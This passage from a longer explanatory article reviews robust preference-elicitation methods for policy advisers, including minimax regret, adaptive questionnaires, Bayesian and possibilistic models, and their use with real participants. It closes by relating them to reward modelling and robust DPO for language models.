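With consistent answers, every simulated official got her favourite policy from the seventh question on. The adviser couldn't have guaranteed this, because its calculated worst-case regret was still 0.264 after seven questions. With σ = 0.025, the worst-served official got her fourth choice after seven questions, her sixth after eight and nine, and her fourth again after ten. With σ = 0.05, the worst-served official got her third choice after seven questions but her seventh after nine and ten, so continuing the interview didn't improve the worst result.

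Fixed questions helped that official surprisingly little, even when her answers contained no errors. Her policy ranked eleventh after one question and twelfth after ten, although the calculated worst-case regret fell from 0.80 to 0.54. Regret fell because the questionnaire ruled out larger losses, but none of the simulated officials would have suffered those losses anyway.

These ranks probably overstate the benefit of adapting too. After one question and no errors, the worst rank was eleventh with the fixed questionnaire and sixth with the interview, though it should have been the same because no adapting had taken place yet. Different samples of officials, or ties between policies, could produce such a gap. This makes the later gaps harder to interpret, but a gap between twelfth and first is probably too large to dismiss.

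The study also used only one list of policies. The simulated officials all behaved as the model assumes, with fixed weights and normally distributed errors, and they judged the policies by the same estimated outcomes the adviser used, which a real official might doubt.

### Has anyone repeated the results?

No independent team appears to have repeated these simulations. Johnston and colleagues write in *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm* that the online method outperformed others in simulation, but they are citing the original results, and Vayanos is also an author of their paper.

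Separate work in marketing gives some support for adapting questions. In *Eliciting Consumer Preferences Using Robust Adaptive Choice Questionnaires*, Abernethy, Evgeniou and colleagues used ideas from experimental design and statistical learning to design adaptive questionnaires that withstand response errors. These questionnaires outperformed the benchmark methods in simulations and in an online experiment with 500 participants. This makes it more plausible that adapting helps when answers are imperfect, but the method doesn't choose questions to raise a worst-case guarantee, so these results can't confirm the size of the gains that Vayanos and colleagues report.

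Repeating the housing study would require the sensitive records, or at least the table of 25 policies and their scores. The tests on random options need no private data, so another team could generate new lists, trace look-ahead under every answer pattern, and apply the same recommendation rule to every competing method.

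## Do these methods work with real people?

Simulated officials never get tired or lose interest, so the same questions may work less well with real people. Johnston and colleagues tested look-ahead on people in *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm*. Participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, judged policies for giving scarce critical-care beds to Covid-19 patients. The 25 policies had 16 features each, so the problem was about as large as the housing one.

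### The critical-care bed experiment

The researchers recruited 250 people and kept 193 for the analysis. Each person answered ten questions that look-ahead chose and ten random ones. The adviser made one recommendation from each set of ten answers, and the person then chose between the two recommended policies.

Answering twenty similar questions can tire people or give them practice, and either effect could favour one method if it always came first. Johnston and colleagues therefore randomised the order of the methods. They also included a distraction task, which should make people less likely to repeat an earlier choice just because they remember it.

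Look-ahead takes time to calculate each question, and people doing paid online tasks won't wait long. Since everyone saw the same 25 policies, the researchers could calculate the questions beforehand and store them in a table, so the website only had to look up the next question based on the answers so far. If each question has three possible answers, a complete table for ten questions has 1 + 3 + 9 + … + 3⁹ = 29,524 entries. An adviser can reuse the table for every respondent, but has to recalculate it when the list of options changes. A complete table would also give look-ahead's worst case over all possible answers, whereas the simulations covered only a sample of them.

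Look-ahead questions led to policies with an average guaranteed utility of 0.60, compared with 0.52 for random questions. This is not surprising, because look-ahead picks its questions to raise guaranteed utility. The final choice is a better test, since the participants made it themselves.

Of the 155 people who had a strict preference in that final choice, 94 chose look-ahead's policy and 61 chose the other.

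| Final choice | People | Share of those with a preference | Share of all participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy from look-ahead questions | 94 | 61% | 49% |
| Policy from random questions | 61 | 39% | 32% |
| No strict preference | 38 | | 20% |

Johnston and colleagues report that look-ahead outperformed random questions by 21 per cent. That figure is the difference between the share of people who preferred look-ahead's policy (60.6 per cent) and the share who preferred the policy from random questions (39.4 per cent). It doesn't measure how much better look-ahead's policy was for them.

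The split also gives the paper's chi-squared statistic of 6.61, with a continuity correction. If people were equally likely to choose either policy, a gap this large would occur about once in 100 experiments. The size of the advantage is less certain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 6 to 37 percentage points.

People can also make mistakes in the final choice, which would make the two methods look more alike than they are. Suppose they chose the policy they liked less 13 per cent of the time, roughly the rate at which Boerstler and colleagues' participants departed from their usual answers on hard moral questions. If s is the true share who liked look-ahead's policy more, then 0.87s + 0.13(1 − s) = 0.606, which gives s = 0.64. Look-ahead's real advantage may have been slightly larger than observed, but more than a third of the people with a preference would still have been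 better served by ten random questions.

### What the experiment compared

Both recommendations came from the same robust rule, so any difference between them is due to the questions. This avoids the main flaw in the simulations, where each rival method used its own recommendation rule.

However, the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from adapting the questions to earlier answers. Random questions aren't chosen based on earlier answers, but many of them would also be useless in any order. A fixed questionnaire with well-chosen questions might have done nearly as well as look-ahead, since optimized questionnaires clearly beat random ones in the simulations.

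Comparing look-ahead with an optimized questionnaire would probably require many more people. If 55 per cent of people truly preferred look-ahead's policy, an experiment with 155 strict preferences would have only about a one in four chance of detecting that preference.

The experiment also doesn't show how good either recommendation was. A person might prefer look-ahead's policy to the other one and still rank it tenth among the 25. Asking her to compare it with a few more policies would have given some idea of its rank.

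Many participants had no stake or expertise in the decision and may have had only vague views on bed allocation. That would make their answers noisier than an official's and could hide some of look-ahead's advantage. But officials may have more complicated preferences, which a weighted sum would describe less well. The result is encouraging for look-ahead, but it is weak evidence of how well the method would work for a health department.

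### Adaptive and fixed questions in marketing

*Application and Test of Web-based Adaptive Polyhedral Conjoint Analysis* compared adaptive questions with a carefully designed fixed questionnaire in an online survey of over 300 people about a new kind of laptop bag. The market researchers randomly assigned each person to the fixed questionnaire, an established adaptive method called ACA, or the new polyhedral method.

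The respondents then received $100 to spend on one of five bags, and kept the bag and any change. Each bag was worse than every other bag on price or at least one feature, so everyone had to make a trade-off. The polyhedral method predicted both these purchases and the answers to extra survey questions more accurately than the other two methods did.

Toubia, Simester and colleagues (2003) report in *Fast Polyhedral Adaptive Conjoint Estimation* that the two kinds of prediction agreed closely. When the bags later went on sale, sales of their features were consistent with the survey's predictions. The best way to estimate the weights depended on which questions people had answered, although hierarchical Bayes, a statistical method that pools information across respondents, did consistently well. This dependence is another reason to test questions and recommendation rules separately.

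The laptop study is better evidence for adapting questions to earlier answers than the critical-care experiment, because it used a strong fixed questionnaire as the baseline and people spent real money. But respondents also rated how strongly they preferred one bag to another, which gives more information than a plain choice. The study also measured success by how well the estimated weights predicted purchases, not by the utility that a recommendation guaranteed.

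Later studies used plain choices. Toubia and colleagues used the choice-based version to study preferences for executive education programmes that differed on eight features. The 354 respondents chose among four programmes at a time, and a major university used the results to revise what it offered. The university found the answers useful, but it might have found answers to other questions just as useful. Toubia and colleagues tested the version that allows for mistaken answers in a field experiment with 2,255 wine consumers, and concluded that the new questions showed promise compared with existing ones.

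Bertsimas and O'Hair also built online software for their method, which limits the number of wrong answers, and reported empirical evidence supporting the method. It recommends cautiously, so its aims are closer to those of Vayanos and colleagues than the aims of the marketing methods are.

In a much larger test from economics, Chapman and colleagues used an adaptive method called DOSE to measure attitudes to losses in a representative sample of 2,000 people in the United States. Its estimates were more accurate and more stable over time than those of standard methods, and people finished sooner. DOSE relies on probabilities rather than a set of possible weights, and measures only a few characteristics of each person. The results support adapting questions in general, but don't show whether a cautious adviser with 16 features and ten questions would gain as much.

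### Who takes part

The DOSE results also suggest that findings from testing these methods on students may not apply to the general population. Earlier studies, mostly of students and other laboratory participants, had found that a large majority of people were loss averse, meaning that they weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. In the representative sample, about half were loss tolerant. Loss aversion was also more common among people with high cognitive ability, which may help to explain why the student samples were misleading.

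An adviser that wants to know what the public values could make the same mistake. In the heart-transplant study, Zilberstein and colleagues recruited through academic communities. Of the 26 people who finished, 14 had doctorates and 15 lived in the northeastern United States. On average, they gave a weight of 0.37 to years of life gained and 0.28 to survival on the waiting list, but only 0.09 and 0.10 to transplant rates for the two disadvantaged groups. Patients from those groups might well choose differently. The participants also disagreed with each other. The standard deviation of the weight on biologically disadvantaged patients was 0.16, larger than the average weight.

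People who give up can also bias the results. Another 22 people started the heart-transplant questions but didn't finish, so almost half of those who began were missing from the final weights. They answered 8.3 questions on average, with a standard deviation of 11.2, so many must have left almost at once while a few answered far more than ten. This gives some support to the usual limit of about ten questions, although even a ten-question survey would have lost some of these people.

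The people who stayed were probably more patient than average, and perhaps more consistent. Their learned weights predicted 75.8 per cent of their answers to ten further questions, counting "too close to call" as an answer. Among the 13 who had written explanations for at least one choice, the figure was 82.3 per cent. Zilberstein and colleagues suggest that these people may have been more engaged. Accuracy is therefore likely to be lower for less interested respondents.

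No method could predict every answer, because people don't always answer the same hard moral question the same way, so these modest prediction rates are closer to the best possible than they look. The heart-transplant study used only one method of choosing questions, so it can't show that this method predicts answers better than others would.

US transplant policy already draws on a different kind of pairwise question. The national transplant network runs exercises, open to anyone, in which participants see two attributes of a patient, such as blood type and distance from the donor, and say which is more important if all else is equal. Their answers help set the weights in a scoring system that the network has adopted for lungs and is considering for hearts.

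This includes the views of people with a stake in the decision. But like asking for weights directly, it has them judge importance without seeing how much the patients differ. Zilberstein and colleagues also object that the questions are about the means of allocation rather than its ends. Someone who wants fewer deaths on the waiting list may not know how many points a patient's blood type should earn to achieve that.

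### How many features people use

A method that treats 16 features as equally likely to matter may ask about many that a person ignores. In *High-dimensional Regret Minimization*, Liao, Lall and colleagues (2025) showed 30 people, mostly students, sets of cars (57 attributes), houses (33) and basketball players (104), and asked which attributes they had considered. In all three cases, more than 80 per cent of participants had considered at most five. For cars, 12 people had considered exactly three, and the most popular attributes were fuel economy, model year and engine size.

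If this is also true of policies, the worst case in a max-min calculation may be far too pessimistic, because the adversary can put weight on any of the 16 features, including those the person would never consider. Ten questions are too few to find the relevant features by elimination alone. There are 4,368 ways to pick five features out of 16, so even if each question halved the possibilities, it would take up to 13 yes-or-no answers to identify the right five.

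The adviser could instead ask which attributes to ignore and set their weights to 0. Liao and colleagues think that selecting attributes before seeing any options is a burden, and that people may leave out attributes that would matter to them later. Their method shows only a few attributes at a time and asks people to treat the options as equal on the rest. People can also answer that none of the attributes shown matters to them, which removes several at once. Most participants favoured the recommendation this method produced.

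It's less clear that a public official should ignore 11 of 16 features. A car buyer can reasonably forget about boot space, but a housing authority shouldn't overlook a racial gap just because the table was too long to read. Short lists may also reflect the effort of comparing 57 attributes rather than what people value, in which case an adviser that set the other weights to 0 would be basing policy on a shortcut.

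### Whether people accept the recommendation

Participants in the critical-care experiment preferred one recommendation to another, but they might not have accepted either. An official may want to know why the adviser chose a policy, and "it has the best worst case over the weights that fit your answers" is not easy to understand.

In one study of minimax regret, forty people used UTPREF, a system that helps students find rental accommodation by asking questions and recommending the flat with the lowest worst-case regret. The researchers examined how well the system found good flats and whether users understood and accepted minimax regret as a reason for a recommendation. Forty people are enough to reveal serious confusion, but an estimated acceptance rate could be off by about 15 percentage points. Students looking for a flat can also easily reject a bad suggestion, unlike the thousands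 of people a policy might affect.

Pommeranz, Broekens and colleagues (2012) studied how people respond to the questions themselves. People didn't want to make extra effort that seemed unnecessary, and how much detail they would give depended on how well they knew an item and what they thought of it. To add detail, they preferred expressing a feeling about an item to using a finer rating scale. This supports asking an official whether her preference is slight or strong, rather than asking for a number.

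People also found it helpful to explore how their interests and preferences were linked to the outcomes they wanted. An adviser could similarly show which answers led to its recommendation and how the recommendation would change without them. This might also reveal that the official had misread a table, since she would notice an answer she never meant to give.

Clear tables matter for the same reason. The screen in the heart-transplant study converted percentages into numbers of people and showed the difference between the two options. For example, it showed a 13.8-point rise in survival on the waiting list as 692 fewer deaths a year. Those options were hypothetical, and Liao and colleagues warn that invented options can frustrate people who prefer one and then find that it doesn't exist. Their method therefore shows only real options.

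A useful study would test whether people accept Zilberstein and colleagues' final policy. Most people would probably choose it over the current US policy, since it does better on nearly every outcome. A harder test would compare it with the simple policy of always choosing the patient predicted to gain the most years of life.

| Average outcome | Years-of-life policy | Policy for the learned weights |
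|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per donor | 10.21 | 10.10 |
| Survival on the waiting list | 87.4% | 87.4% |
| Transplant within a year | 47.8% | 47.5% |
| Transplant rate, socio-economically disadvantaged | 60.8% | 66.2% |
| Transplant rate, biologically disadvantaged | 56.2% | 59.5% |
| Miles travelled per donor heart | 745 | 731 |

The two policies are worth almost the same under the average weights, so someone with exactly those weights might easily choose either. But many people would have firm views on the choice in the table, which is between about six weeks of life per donor heart and noticeably better access for disadvantaged patients. If patients and officials strongly preferred one policy, the average weights would be a poor summary of what they want.

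## When is a probability model of the answers better than a set?

An uncertainty set records only whether a utility vector is still possible. Most participants in Liao and colleagues' study considered at most five attributes, yet a max-min adviser has to protect an official who cares only about the sixteenth attribute. An adviser with a probability model can treat that official as unlikely and focus on the weights that people probably have.

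### What each approach can promise

The set needs no prior, meaning an estimate of how likely each utility vector is before any answers. If the set contains the official's true vector, the guarantee holds for her, however unusual her preferences are. But all the remaining vectors count equally, so one that fits every answer has no more influence than one that uses up the whole inconsistency budget. Vectors like the second often determine the worst case.

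A Bayesian adviser starts with a prior, updates it after each answer and recommends the option with the highest average utility. It can guarantee good results on average over the officials and answers that its model describes. A particular official may still lose a lot, and the guarantee fails if the prior or the error model is wrong.

A prior can also be much stronger than it looks. Suppose the adviser treats all sets of 17 non-negative weights that sum to 1 as equally likely. The probability that some attribute has more than half the weight is then 17/2¹⁶, or about 1 in 3,900. If an official cares mainly about keeping people housed, their ten answers would have to outweigh that prior.

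The set isn't free of probabilities either, because the rule for setting Γ assumes an error model, though not a prior.

### Updating with a logistic model

The random shocks behind the rule for Γ follow a normal distribution. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) names the Gumbel distribution as an alternative. It has a similar shape with a slightly heavier tail, and is popular because it leads to a simple formula, known as the logistic or Bradley–Terry model. In the two-option example, A is worth w and B is worth 1 − w, so

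probability of "A over B" = 1 / (1 + e^(−(2w − 1)/s)).

The scale s sets the size of the errors. With s = 0.1, the official picks the better option 73 per cent of the time if the gap in value is 0.1, and 99.3 per cent of the time if it is 0.5.

Bayes' rule again multiplies the probability of each w by the probability of the answer, which now depends on how far apart the options are in value. The table starts from a prior in which every w between 0 and 1 is equally likely. She says "A over B" twice, then contradicts herself. The budget is fixed at Γ = 0.2.

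| Answers so far | Weights in the budget set | Regret of A | Probability that A is better | Average w | Average loss from taking A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 to 1 | 0.2 | 93% | 0.74 | 0.008 |
| A, A | 0.45 to 1 | 0.1 | 98% | 0.77 | 0.001 |
| A, A, B | 0.45 to 0.6 | 0.1 | 75% | 0.55 | 0.019 |

Both advisers recommend A throughout, but only the Bayesian adviser's estimated loss rises after the contradictory third answer. Under the budget, the worst case for A was already w = 0.45. An official with that weight prefers B, so the third answer requires no slack and A's regret stays at 0.1. The Bayesian adviser now assigns a much lower probability to A being better, and its average loss rises above its level after one answer. That loss is still small because the adviser also estimates that the two options are close in value.

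The two methods are more alike than they appear in the table. Under the logistic model, an answer with a shortfall of d has a negative log probability of ln(1 + e^(d/s)). For large shortfalls this is almost d/s, so a limit on the total shortfall works much like a limit on how improbable the answers may be. The budget in the table is also rather small. For errors of this size, the rule based on random shocks gives a budget of about 0.40 for three answers, which leaves the weights from 0.40 to 0.70. The Bayesian adviser puts 90 per cent of its probability between 0.44 and 0.68.

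The logistic model therefore handles a misread table as badly as the budget does. If the official's true w is 0.25 and she says "A over B" by mistake, the model lowers the probability that w is 0.25 or less from 25 per cent to 0.07 per cent. This problem is easier to fix in a probability model than in a set. If the adviser assumes that one answer in ten is a coin toss, the probability falls only to 2.6 per cent, and later answers can raise it again.

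Probability models have their clearest advantage when there are many answers. Suppose the official answers "A or B?" 100 times, with independent errors, and picks A 70 times. The logistic model can use the 70–30 split to estimate the size of the gap as well as its direction. It estimates w at 0.54, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.52 to 0.56, so A is almost certainly better. The budget rule allows a Γ of about 2.3 for 100 answers, which leaves the weights from 0.48 to 0.54. This set still can't rule out B, and its upper end is just below the logistic estimate.

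No official would answer the same question 100 times, and if she did, her errors might not be independent. Someone who has misunderstood a column will probably misunderstand it every time, and the model would then assign a higher and higher probability to the wrong answer.

### Estimating the curve and the errors together

Chen and Liu apply the logistic model to choices between lotteries, where the unknown is a curve of utility over money. They estimate the curve and the error scale together by maximum likelihood, which needs no prior.

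The utility curve is assumed to rise from 0 at no money to 1 at the largest prize, to be concave, as for someone who dislikes risk, and to have a slope that never exceeds a known limit. Each lottery's value has an independent Gumbel error, and all the errors have the same scale s. The curve doesn't change during the interview.

Estimating the utility curve and the error scale s together could make the calculation hard, because the answers depend on the curve divided by s. Chen and Liu therefore estimate the divided curve directly. Utility is 1 at the largest prize, so the divided curve's height there is 1/s. This gives s, and multiplying the divided curve by s gives the original curve. The answers depend only on the curve's height at the amounts of money in the questions, so a curve made of straight segments fits as well as any other. The resulting problem is convex, so standard software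 can reliably find the best solution.

The estimate can also show that the answers are useless. If no permitted curve gives the chosen lotteries a higher total expected utility than the rejected ones, the estimated error scale is infinite, which is equivalent to modeling the agent as choosing at random.

Chen and Liu's error bounds hold only if the questions differ enough to determine every part of the curve. Repeating the same comparisons may leave an error that never disappears, however many answers there are. New amounts of money help to trace the curve but add unknowns, so the number of questions has to grow faster than the number of amounts. Chen and Liu suggest adding one amount in each round, then asking a new series of varied questions about all the amounts so far.

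The bounds are more informative about this rate than about the actual error. They contain the factor 2 + 2e^(2c), where 1/c is the smallest error scale that the adviser considers possible. Chen and Liu set c to 100 in their simulations, which makes the factor larger than 10⁸⁷.

The simulations used one artificial agent and up to 5,000 answers. With 50 amounts of money, the error in the estimate fell towards 0 when the method estimated s, but hardly fell when s was fixed at a tenth or ten times its true value. Requiring the curve to be increasing and concave also made the estimates improve faster.

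However, the true s was 10, on a utility scale that runs only from 0 to 1. With s that large, the agent would have picked even the largest prize for certain over nothing only 52.5 per cent of the time. Real people are far more consistent, so we can learn little from the simulations about how many answers a real person would have to give.

In another test, with 200 amounts and 1,000 answers, the largest error in the divided curve was 0.154 with well-spread questions and 0.236 with poorly spread ones. This supports the advice on choosing questions, but both estimates were poor. The true divided curve never rises above 0.1, so assuming that every answer was a coin toss would have given a smaller error.

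Chen and Liu then use the estimated curve to choose an investment portfolio. They define a portfolio's Preference-at-Risk as the level that its expected utility plus a random response error will exceed with a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent. The error has the same distribution for every portfolio, so it shifts every score by the same amount and does not change which portfolio is best. They also show that among the curves that fit the answers equally well, the one made of straight segments is the lowest, so maximising expected utility under it also gives the best worst case over those curves.

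Chen and Liu's claim that the resulting portfolio is robust to response and estimation errors is true only in a narrow sense. The tied curves all agree at the amounts that appeared in the questions, so the worst case doesn't cover errors in the estimates at those amounts. The portfolio part is also purely theoretical, since the simulations measure errors in the curve and not an investor's losses. For future work, Chen and Liu suggest a stronger combination, in which the estimate is the centre of an uncertainty set and the error bound determines the set's size.

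### Counting mistakes without a prior

Escamocher, Pourkhajouei and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Preference Elicitation under Noisy Preference Models*, aim for the accuracy of a Bayesian method without a prior or long calculations. Their system draws several thousand weight vectors at random and counts how many answers each one contradicts. It keeps the vectors whose count is within two of the lowest and asks about options that are best under some of these vectors. It stops when the same option is best under all the vectors it has kept.

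This is similar to a limit on the number of wrong answers, except that the limit is relative to the best-fitting vector, so the set can never become empty. In the two-option example, the adviser keeps asking "A or B?" until one option is three answers ahead. After "A, A" the adviser can't yet exclude B, and an answer of "B" would reduce A's lead to one. If each answer has an independent 10 per cent chance of being wrong, the adviser asks 3.7 questions on average and picks the wrong option in about one in 730 interviews.

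Escamocher and colleagues compared two versions of their method with a Bayesian method and with minimax regret. Each simulated user had 1,000 options and gave the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time. The first version asks about the options that are best for the largest number of remaining vectors, and the second looks for the question that splits those vectors most evenly. The table gives averages over 100 users.

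| Method | Questions, 3 attributes | Best option found | Questions, 6 attributes | Best option found | Seconds per question, 6 attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake counting, most common favourites | 10.7 | 100% | 35.9 | 100% | 0.04 |
| Mistake counting, even split | 11.6 | 100% | 28.4 | 100% | 4.8 |
| Bayesian | 12.1 | 97% | 35.9 | 100% | 5.5 |
| Minimax regret | 4.6 | 60% | 16.7 | 28% | 3.7 |

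Mistake counting matched the Bayesian method's accuracy, and its first version was more than 100 times faster. The difference between 97 and 100 per cent could easily be due to chance. Accuracy stayed high until the error rate reached 20 per cent, when it fell to 94 per cent. At an error rate of 25 per cent, it was 88 per cent.

The result for minimax regret is weaker evidence against the method than it appears. The method made no allowance for errors, and with six attributes the chance of a user answering 16.7 questions without a mistake is 17 per cent. An adviser with an inconsistency budget might have done much better, but the study didn't include one. The study also counted recommending the second-best of 1,000 options as a complete failure, and didn't report how much utility the users lost.

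These methods would need changes to suit the housing authority. They took about 30 questions with six attributes, and the authority's policies have 17 attributes. Random sampling also brings back the problem with the neutral-looking prior. Among 4,000 random vectors with 17 weights, only about one would put more than half the weight on a single attribute.

### Degrees of possibility

Adam and Destercke (2021), in *Possibilistic Preference Elicitation by Minimax Regret*, keep the regret rule but let weight vectors belong to the set by degrees. The adviser attaches a confidence α between 0 and 1 to each answer. Weight vectors that agree with the answer keep a possibility of 1, and the rest get 1 − α. One way to combine several answers is to multiply each vector's possibilities. With α = 1, vectors that contradict the answer get 0 and the method becomes ordinary minimax regret, while with α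 = 0 the adviser ignores the answer.

The adviser calculates regret separately for the vectors above each level of possibility, then takes a weighted average. After "A over B" with α = 0.7, the weights above 0.5 have possibility 1 and those below have 0.3. A's regret is 0 over the first group and 1 over all the weights, so the average is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. After a second "A over B", the lower weights have possibility 0.09 and A's average regret falls to 0.09.

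If no weight vector keeps a possibility of 1, the answers conflict, and the method measures the inconsistency as 1 minus the highest remaining possibility. In the earlier conflict between "A over B" and "D over A", no weights fit both answers. Weights that fit one of the two have possibility 0.3, so the inconsistency is 0.7. A Bayesian adviser normally loses this information because it rescales its probabilities to sum to 1 after every answer.

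The adviser has to watch both the inconsistency and the regret, because the calculated regret is unreliable once answers conflict. Adam and Destercke count regret as 0 at any level of possibility that no vector reaches. If the official says "A over B" twice and then "B over A", the inconsistency rises to 0.7 (leaving aside an exact tie at w = 0.5), but A's calculated regret stays at 0.09. They acknowledge that the calculated regret is then no longer an upper limit on the real regret.

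In one simulation study, 200 users chose among 30 options, valuing each by a weighted sum of four attributes. The users answered correctly 70 per cent of the time and at random otherwise, so about 15 per cent of their answers were wrong.

| Confidence α | Average real regret | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.043 | 0.032 to 0.055 |
| 0.7 | 0.044 | 0.030 to 0.058 |
| 0.9 | 0.081 | 0.063 to 0.100 |
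| 1 (ordinary minimax regret) | 0.105 | 0.082 to 0.127 |

Allowing for doubt cut the real regret by more than half. Some of the reduction may come from stopping early, because the interview ended at the first sign of inconsistency, which the ordinary method can't detect. Here too the comparison leaves out an adviser with an inconsistency budget, which could measure conflict by the smallest workable budget.

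Inconsistency can also mean that a weighted sum is the wrong model. In another test, inconsistency was clear when users judged each option mainly by its lowest score, but took longer to detect when their preferences were close to a weighted sum. The measure doesn't distinguish a wrong model from careless answers, and Adam and Destercke leave how to repair a conflict to later work.

### Between the average and the worst case

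An adviser can also mix the two approaches when making a recommendation by using conditional value at risk, which is the average utility over a chosen share of the worst cases. Bertsimas and O'Hair use it to allow for loss aversion. A share of 100 per cent gives the ordinary average, and the result approaches the guaranteed utility as the share shrinks towards 0.

Suppose the official has said "A over B" without error, and the adviser treats all weights from 0.5 to 1 as equally likely. Option A has a guaranteed utility of 0.5 and an average of 0.75. Its average is 0.525 over the worst tenth of cases and 0.625 over the worst half. If another option has a utility of 0.55 whatever w is, the adviser should choose A only if it averages over more than the worst fifth of cases. The official may find it easier to discuss what share of cases to use than to choose between "average" and "worst case",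 though calculating these averages again requires a probability for each weight.

When the adviser has only ten answers from one official and the decision is hard to reverse, a set is probably the safer basis for the recommendation, provided its allowance for errors is realistic. With so few answers, the prior would strongly influence a probability model's recommendation, and good average results over many officials would not help the one who gets a bad recommendation. A probability model becomes the better choice as answers accumulate, or when the adviser has interviewed enough similar people to choose a sensible prior. It also suits an adviser that makes many small recommendations, since occasional bad ones then matter less.

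### Rewards for training AI systems

Developers of language models have far more answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of replies, and developers use these comparisons to fit a reward model that predicts which reply people will prefer. The reward model usually uses the Bradley–Terry formula. Developers then train the language model to produce replies with high rewards while staying close to its original behaviour. In direct preference optimization (DPO), they train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

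Some replies or actions appear in very few comparisons, so their estimated rewards may be high by luck. Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*, respond with a max-min rule. They put an interval around each action's estimated reward r, from r − κ to r + κ, and choose the behaviour that does best if every reward is at the bottom of its interval. The solution is simple:

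new probability of an action ∝ original probability × e^((r − κ)/β),

where β controls how closely the system stays to its original behaviour. A developer who has already trained a system with DPO can multiply each action's probability by e^(−κ/β) and rescale, without training again. If one action's κ is larger than another's by 0.7β, its odds against the other are roughly halved.

The size of κ comes from a network in which each action is a point and each link carries the number of times people compared the two actions. Ahmed and colleagues use the network's Laplacian, a matrix L for which

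vᵀLv = the sum over all pairs of (number of comparisons) × (vᵢ − vⱼ)².

They prove that, with high probability, the true rewards lie in an ellipsoid around the estimates. The ellipsoid is narrow in directions that the comparisons cover well. An action's κ is the furthest its reward can be from its estimate within the ellipsoid. Suppose people have compared X with Y 100 times and Y with Z four times. Z's κ is nearly twice that of X or Y. The method fixes the average reward at 0, so uncertainty about Z also affects X and Y, which keeps the difference from being larger.

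This set is built from a probability model. It needs no prior over rewards, but its guarantee depends on the Bradley–Terry formula being right. The guarantee also requires chains of comparisons that connect all the actions, so the proof doesn't cover an action that nobody has compared with anything.

Ahmed and colleagues tested the method in a gridworld, a simulated grid of squares, with safe and risky actions and very uneven numbers of comparisons. When they doubled the environment's randomness, the robust version earned 0.609 on average, compared with 0.570 for ordinary DPO, and broke the safety constraints 73 per cent less often.

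The language-model test is much weaker evidence. It used a small model with half a billion parameters and replaced the comparison counts with a score based on how clearly the model favoured one reply over another. Accuracy at predicting people's preferences was 0.58 with and without the adjustment, and the 95 per cent interval of about 0.48 to 0.67 includes chance accuracy, 0.5. The gap in log-probability between preferred and rejected replies grew from 21.97 to 23.05 at the strongest setting, but this doesn't show that the replies got better.

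The method also takes the comparisons as given. Other recent work chooses which comparisons to collect, and some of it uses a worst case, but usually not the guaranteed utility of a recommendation. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, one common approach picks the batch of comparisons that maximises the determinant of an information matrix. This D-optimal design shrinks the volume of the region where the reward parameters probably lie. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) argues that D-optimal and related designs mainly give worst-case guarantees and don't adapt to how hard each problem is. It proposes a design whose bound on the number of labels depends on the problem.

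*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) comes closest to using an uncertainty set. It puts upper and lower limits on each reply's reward, uses the worst-case difference between two rewards to calculate the lowest plausible probability that one reply beats the other, and uses these limits to guide data collection. *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (2026) chooses comparisons one at a time and proves that, in the hardest cases, its method finds the best option with close to the fewest comparisons possible. This worst-case result concerns the number of comparisons, not the loss from a bad choice.

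Developers also choose between fixed and adaptive questions. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) reports that they often assemble comparisons in batches because this makes human labelling easier to organise, and it derives a criterion for choosing informative pairs in advance. Among probabilistic approaches, *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) describes how the original method for reinforcement learning from human feedback trained several reward models and asked people about the pairs on which the models disagreed most.

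None of these methods appears to choose comparisons the way Vayanos and colleagues do, by picking the question that gives the best guarantee under its worst possible answer. Their approach would be hard to apply directly to language models because it relies on a short list of options and on linear weights for named attributes. A language model can produce an enormous number of replies, and its reward model is usually a neural network.
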